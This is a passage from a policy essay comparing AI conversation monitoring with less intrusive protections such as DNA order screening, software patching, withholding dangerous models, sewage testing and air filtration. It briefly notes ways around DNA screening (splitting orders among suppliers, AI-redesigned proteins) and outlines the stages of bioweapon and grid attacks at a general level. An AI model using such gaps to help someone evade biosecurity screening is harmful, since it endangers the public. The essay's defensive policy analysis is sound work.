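The legal scholar Eugene Volokh argued in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) that slippery-slope predictions can be sound when the first step makes the next one easier. For example, a city that has paid for street cameras can add recording or face recognition for little extra money. Voters who would have rejected the whole system at its full price may then accept the addition. But opponents of almost any law can say that it will lead to a worse one, and accepting that argument without limits would rule out speed cameras and passports.

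It is therefore fair to ask critics what expanding a measure would require. If a company already stores every conversation under the user's name, the police need only a new law or a court order to search the archive for tax fraud. They have an obvious reason to want this, and agencies did similar things under the European directive and Section 702, which is good evidence that such an archive's uses would likely grow. A register of data centres would be harder to extend to private messages, because the government would have to build a new system of collection and find a way around encryption. The register would hardly make either task easier, so concerns about access to private messages are better raised against a bill that proposes it.

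A prediction that a security measure will grow should meet the same standards as a claim about a threat. The critic should name the extension, say who would seek it and by when, and count the powers that shrank as well as those that grew. The best-known cases are famous because they went wrong, and there is no agreed count of security powers that stayed within their limits. The historical record is therefore not enough to estimate p in the example above. It can only show whether a particular extension has happened under similar conditions.

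Supporters can also use Higgs's argument. If government powers grow mostly after crises, a modest measure that prevents an attack also prevents the panic that would lead to broader powers. Bostrom made much the same case for building a careful system in calm times. The argument depends on the measure working, because if an attack happens anyway, a frightened government already has a system it can expand quickly.

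### Safeguards and their record

Sunset clauses, which end a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, have been more useful for bargaining than for stopping surveillance. Section 702's 2024 deadline led to the audits and the approval rules, but the same renewal widened the law's reach. In 2026, Congress missed a deadline for the first time in nearly two decades, largely because of a dispute over an appointment. Supporters now want to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before Democrats take control of Congress in January. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, quotes Himes warning that next year's version would be "a very different 702". Privacy advocates want a warrant requirement first, and Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Senator Ron Wyden has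 never felt so close to real reform. A sunset clause for AI monitoring would have more effect if it required a separate vote and stopped collection within weeks of expiry. However, an unrelated political dispute could then shut down a useful programme.

Limits on why officials may search data have a mixed record. From 2018 to 2024, the FBI needed a court order to read the results of certain searches of Section 702 data in ordinary criminal cases. According to PCLOB, a handful of cases had required an order by September 2023, but the FBI had never sought one. In 2024 Congress banned searches made only to find evidence of a crime, with a few exceptions, and the Justice Department has reported no improper ones since. One exception covers material that the government must preserve or hand over in litigation. Searches for Americans under that exception rose from 113 in 2024 to 1,081 in 2025, which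 ODNI attributes to changes in the number and type of court cases. A limit on what data an agency holds is harder to evade than a limit on why its staff may search it. The FBI receives raw data from only about 3% of Section 702 targets, so an agent with a bad motive can't search the rest.

Indexed thresholds are mostly untested. Congress could have tied the $10,000 threshold for banks to consumer prices. For AI, a legislature could set the threshold at some fraction of the largest training runs, which would keep the number of affected companies roughly constant. That threshold would rise over time, so it would continue to exempt small developers but would miss even more of the dangerous models. California instead requires a state department to review the definitions in its AI law each year from 2027 and recommend changes.

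The FBI's filter shows the value and the limits of independent audits. Justice Department auditors discovered the problem in August 2024, but agents had been using the filter since 2014. Auditors can check only what the system records, so the rules for scanning chatbot conversations should require a log of every search from the start. The oversight body must also remain able to act. In January 2025, Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which left it without a quorum. Its 2026 study of Section 702 is a staff report that no board with a quorum has voted on.

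Published figures are useful if they measure results. The government reports that 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence brief in 2025 contained Section 702 information, up from 59% the year before. That share reflects how much officials rely on the whole programme, including the spying on foreigners that few Americans oppose, so it doesn't measure what searches for Americans contribute. PCLOB's staff say that such searches helped to avert threats to life and infrastructure, but their public report gives no total. PCLOB did publish a count of useful cases for the phone records programme, and the poor result helped to end it. An AI monitoring law could require similar figures, such as how many flagged users turned out to be dangerous and how many of those the police would otherwise have missed.

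Deletion is the strongest of these protections, because nobody can find a new use for data that no longer exist. It may also hinder investigators less than they fear. The European directive let countries keep records for up to two years, but the Commission's evaluation found that about 90% of the records authorities requested were no more than six months old. Agencies generally keep Section 702 data for at least five years, according to Goitein. A company's promise to delete isn't enough on its own. In 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because The New York Times was suing the company over copyright and wanted possible evidence preserved. The order applied for several months. A law requiring companies to scan conversations would therefore also need to specify when they must delete them, and whether a court in an unrelated case can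 override that requirement.

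## Protection that needs less surveillance

At the necessity step of a proportionality test, a government should first look for measures that protect people without recording what they say or do, because it never has to delete data it didn't collect. Such measures can deny an attacker something essential or limit the damage of an attack.

### From idea to damage

Someone who wants to start an epidemic has to choose a pathogen, obtain or build it, grow it and release it, and it kills large numbers only if it spreads. Monitoring conversations mostly covers the planning stage, when a plotter may look just like a student. An AI developer can also act at that stage without keeping records, by having its model refuse to help. To build a pathogen, the plotter usually has to buy synthetic DNA, and the seller can check the order. The plotter then grows the pathogen in private, where defenders can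 do little without a lead to a particular suspect. After the release, laboratories can detect the disease, clean air can slow it and vaccines can protect people who haven't caught it.

A hacker who wants to black out a region has to find a weakness in a power company's systems, get in, move from the office computers to the control equipment and switch off the supply. Software makers can repair the weakness before hackers use it. The power company can separate its control equipment from its office network and watch its machines for intruders, which affects its staff but not the public. It can also prepare to restore power after an attack. In December 2015 hackers cut off about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine, and engineers restored the supply within hours, partly by driving to substations and working the switches by hand.

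### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories order DNA by sending a sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it to them. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with those of listed pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. If a sequence matches, staff ask what the DNA is for and whether the customer is allowed to work with it. They can then refuse the order or report it.

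IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from a Washington think tank that campaigns for compulsory screening, calls synthetic DNA the best point at which to stop an engineered pathogen. IFP's researchers compared it with more than 200 other points, from pipettes to safety cabinets. Only about 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA, and an order reveals more about a customer's purpose than the purchase of a pipette does. IFP reports that its staff had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office without being asked any questions. It knows of no case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so the argument for screening rests partly on a danger that hasn't yet materialized.

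The White House issued a screening policy for synthetic DNA and RNA on 5 November 2026. From October 2027, when it takes full effect, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy these materials only from certified suppliers. NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, describes the conditions in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. New ones must run only jobs that approved screening software has authorized.

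The largest gap is that the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to private buyers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Science, describes other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that an attacker could split an order for short pieces of DNA among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that benchtop synthesizers already in use are exempt, and that researchers can alter a pathogen without synthesizing its DNA from scratch.

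Software can also miss a dangerous sequence that doesn't resemble anything on the list. A study in Science in October 2025 found that some proteins that AI had redesigned got past the screening software in computer tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers did not show that these designs would be dangerous, and screening companies had distributed fixes before the study appeared.

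European rules are weaker for now. Britain has had guidance since October 2024 that suppliers should verify every customer's identity, but *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) notes that it is voluntary. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports that ministers are considering a law. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. China has about a third of the world's suppliers of gene-length DNA but no national policy, though some of its largest companies screen voluntarily.

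Screening may achieve little unless many suppliers do it. In a model that IFP developed with a biosecurity specialist, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% hardly reduced the risk, because a plotter could use a supplier that didn't. The benefit grew quickly above 50 to 60%, provided plotters couldn't tell which suppliers screened. IFP compares this with hidden radio transmitters in cars, which cut theft in American cities although fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison is imperfect because a car thief, unlike a plotter, has little reason to spend months working out which cars lack a transmitter. The American policy may also reduce the uncertainty IFP wants to preserve, because grant holders need to know which suppliers are certified.

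British researchers estimated that compulsory screening would bring society £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year. Like the break-even calculations for monitoring, the estimate depends on how likely the researchers think an epidemic is.

### DNA buyers and chatbot users

Screening synthetic DNA orders affects far fewer people than scanning AI conversations. Most buyers are drug companies, universities and contract laboratories. If we assume that a million people order synthetic DNA, there is one buyer for every 1,200 of the 1.2 billion AI users in the earlier example. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI help, so a million checks would cost about $1.2 million to $14 million.

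Plotters would also be easier to find among DNA buyers than among chatbot users. The maker of one screening tool claims a false-positive rate below 2%, according to a guide by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. If all 100 plotters in the earlier example ordered dangerous DNA, and the tool flagged 99 of them and 2% of the other customers, there would be about 200 false alarms for each plotter caught. The chatbot classifier produced about 12,000, although its assumed false-positive rate was a twentieth as high.

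Screening still intrudes on these buyers. NTI reports that approved screeners will send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so a vaccine researcher could be reported to the police repeatedly. Records are also kept for eight years, much longer than the 30 days for which Anthropic keeps conversations. But while an order reveals a laboratory's plans, which may be commercially valuable, it seldom reveals anything about a person's health or family. Some tools reduce the intrusion further. SecureDNA, which is free, uses cryptography to compare sequences while keeping the customer's data private.

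### What became of the flaws Glasswing found

In cybersecurity, the equivalent of stopping a dangerous order is to repair software before anyone attacks it. Anthropic's early-access programme, which collects nothing about the public, began on 7 April, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026). The first partners, including Apple and Microsoft, could search their own code with Mythos Preview while the public had no access to it. IDM reports that an expansion in June took the programme to about 200 organizations and brought in more suppliers of power, water and health systems.

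Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody repairs it, so the number found is not a full measure of the effort's success. The partners found 129,000 verified weaknesses. CNA reports that Anthropic found 5,500 more in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and use, and that more than 33,000 of all these rank as critical or high severity.

The most detailed independent count is *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software weaknesses. It uses the public ledger in which Anthropic lists flaws it has found, apparently in open-source software. By 2 November the ledger contained 37,966 findings. Anthropic had made 7,349 of them public and marked 217 as fixed, only 15 more than eight weeks earlier. At that pace, fixing the remaining public flaws would take more than 70 years.

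The true number of repairs is probably higher than 217. Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally, and VulnCheck traced 442 officially catalogued vulnerabilities to the company, many of which probably have a patch. The partners may also have repaired thousands of flaws in their own products without announcing it. The 217 therefore can't be compared with the 129,000, which seem to be a different set of flaws.

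Some of the findings were not worth repairing. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, judged six minor and had yet to assess nine. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities. That could mean the early repairs worked or that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers.

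The main obstacle to fixing serious flaws is a lack of people to check and repair them. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* put the average repair time at two weeks and reported that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. If each of the 7,132 public but unrepaired findings took an engineer two full weeks, the work would occupy about 300 engineers for a year. At $200,000 each, they would cost $60 million, less than 1% of the hypothetical $10 billion monitoring programme.

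Companies can get flaws fixed faster when they control the code or do the repairs themselves. Anthropic said that business customers used another of its tools to patch more than 2,100 weaknesses in three weeks, according to CyberScoop. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that IBM and Red Hat found and fixed more than 400 flaws in common software components, and adapted the patches to the older versions that companies still run. The companies didn't name the components or say how serious the flaws were.

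Users also have to install the patch. Microsoft published one for the weakness behind the WannaCry attack two months before the attack began in May 2017. The attack still disrupted about a third of England's National Health Service trusts, because many computers lacked the patch.

### Withholding a dangerous capability

Glasswing depended on keeping the model from everyone else. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic withheld it because it believed no company had yet developed safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Withholding a model requires no information about the people who can't use it, but they lose its benefits. Verified access tiers return some of those benefits to professionals. Withholding a model also leaves a private company to decide which hospitals and power companies get help first.

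The protection is temporary. IDM reports that in June Anthropic expected other developers to release models with similar hacking abilities within six to 12 months. The delay helps only if defenders use it, and the slow repairs suggest that many open-source projects couldn't do so.

A developer can also leave a dangerous ability out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts about biological threats from a model's training data. Teaching the model this material afterwards was much harder than teaching it to models with ordinary safeguards, and the model kept its general abilities. This approach matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can monitor. But the model could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the question.

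### Detecting and slowing an epidemic

If a plotter releases a pathogen, early detection limits the number of people infected. An infection that doubles every three days grows about tenfold in ten days, so discovering it ten days earlier means responding to a tenth as many cases. Health officials can test sewage for the pathogen without identifying anyone, because sewage mixes waste from thousands of people. In 2022 they found poliovirus in London's sewage before it had paralysed anyone there, and offered a vaccine dose to every child in the city aged one to nine.

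Vaccines take longer. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine that December. IFP notes that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund, wants to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat, and asked for $3.5 billion over five years to work towards this. Nobody has yet met this target, but Barnsley and colleagues (2024) estimated in a modelling study that meeting it for COVID-19 would have saved about 8.3 million lives.

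Clean air can help before anyone has identified the pathogen. Gettings and colleagues (2021) compared 169 primary schools in the US state of Georgia during the COVID-19 pandemic. Cases were 39% less frequent in schools that had improved their ventilation, and 48% less frequent in those that combined fresh air with filtration. The schools chose their own measures, so some of the difference may reflect other precautions. Air purifiers are also fairly cheap. Putting two $300 purifiers in each of a million classrooms would cost $600 million, plus electricity and new filters.

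Cleaner air and faster vaccines also reduce the harm from natural diseases, which occur every year. Their value therefore depends much less than that of conversation scanning on the disputed probability of an attack. Gronvall similarly argues for spending more on vaccines and hospital readiness, whether the next pandemic is natural or deliberate.

### Resilience and its limits

Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust forecasts of AI catastrophe, make a general case for such measures in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new technology slowly. They also think defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. A chatbot asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, because the sender can add the malicious link afterwards. Email filters and web browsers can catch the link whether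 or not AI wrote the text.

They contrast this resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that nonproliferation would concentrate the technology in a few companies, whose failure could affect everyone. If a dangerous model leaked anyway, a society that had relied on keeping it secret would be badly prepared. Resilience also works against attackers who use open-weight models or no AI at all.

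The strongest reply is that some attacks spread faster than anyone can build a defence. If 100 people catch a new disease and infections double every three days, it reaches ten million people in about 50 days, half the 100-day target for developing a vaccine. People would probably slow it by staying at home, as they did in 2020, but that would be enormously disruptive. Slow adoption of AI is also less reassuring here, because one group that learns to use it quickly can attack thousands of hospitals that haven't. IFP describes a "risk window" in which many people could engineer a pathogen before pandemic defences are ready.

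This reply weakens the case for vaccines more than the case for air filters and backup systems, which can be in place before an attack. It is also a good reason to prevent an attack in the first place. But it doesn't show that reading conversations is the best way to prevent one, and IFP itself concludes that governments should screen DNA orders to gain time.

### Replacing monitoring or adding to it

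The table compares these measures with a scan of all conversations.

| Measure | People affected | Data collected | Harm addressed | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA order screening | Buyers of synthetic DNA | Identity, sequence and sometimes purpose | Engineered pathogens | Modelled benefit if most suppliers take part; known gaps |
| Early access for defenders | About 200 organizations in Glasswing | None about the public | Attacks through unknown software flaws | Many flaws found, few recorded repairs |
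| Withholding a capability | Everyone who would have used it | None | Misuse of that capability | Likely delay of months |
| Sewage testing | Everyone in an area, anonymously | Pooled samples | Epidemics | Found polio in London before any paralysis |
| Faster vaccines | People offered the vaccine | Vaccination records | Epidemics | Large modelled benefit; 100-day target unmet |
| Air filtration | People in the building | None | Airborne disease | Fewer cases in one observational study |
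| Backups and manual controls | Staff of essential services | None about the public | Long outages | Power restored within hours in Ukraine |
| Scanning conversations | Up to 1.2 billion users | Conversations, at least briefly | Plots discussed on a monitored service | Low error rates in tests; effect on plots unknown |

Once enough suppliers take part, DNA screening could replace a log of everyone's biology questions as protection against plots that depend on synthetic DNA. It would also apply to a plotter who runs an open-weight model at home, whom the log would miss. But it would not have stopped Aum Shinrikyo, which grew natural bacteria and made sarin, or the sender of the anthrax letters, who apparently had access to the bacteria at work. Governments can restrict the sale of key ingredients for poisons and chemical weapons, and laboratories can guard what they hold. A filter that blocks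 dangerous answers is still useful against these weapons, and it doesn't require a log.

Repairs, backups and manual controls protect essential services whoever the attacker is, so they do more against a national blackout than searching chatbot records would. They can supplement the monitoring of hacking campaigns but not replace it, because an intruder with a stolen password doesn't need a software flaw. AI companies may be able to detect such an intruder from patterns across many requests, and customer-held logs let them do some of this detection without reading the conversations.

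The alternatives also reduce how much additional risk monitoring can remove. In the earlier break-even table, a $10 billion programme that removed 5% of the risk of a $20 trillion attack needed the annual probability of an attack to be 1% to break even. If DNA suppliers would already catch most of the careless plotters that a conversation log would catch, a log at the same price might remove only another 1% of the risk. The break-even probability would then rise to 5%, and only the additional 1% would count at the balance step.

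Supporters of monitoring have a better case for a temporary measure, to last until the alternatives are working. The American screening policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027, and it doesn't cover private buyers. A legislature that allowed a narrow scan for weapons requests in the meantime could set it to expire when screening covers the whole market. The scan would also need a fixed end date, or a delay in passing the DNA law would keep it running indefinitely.
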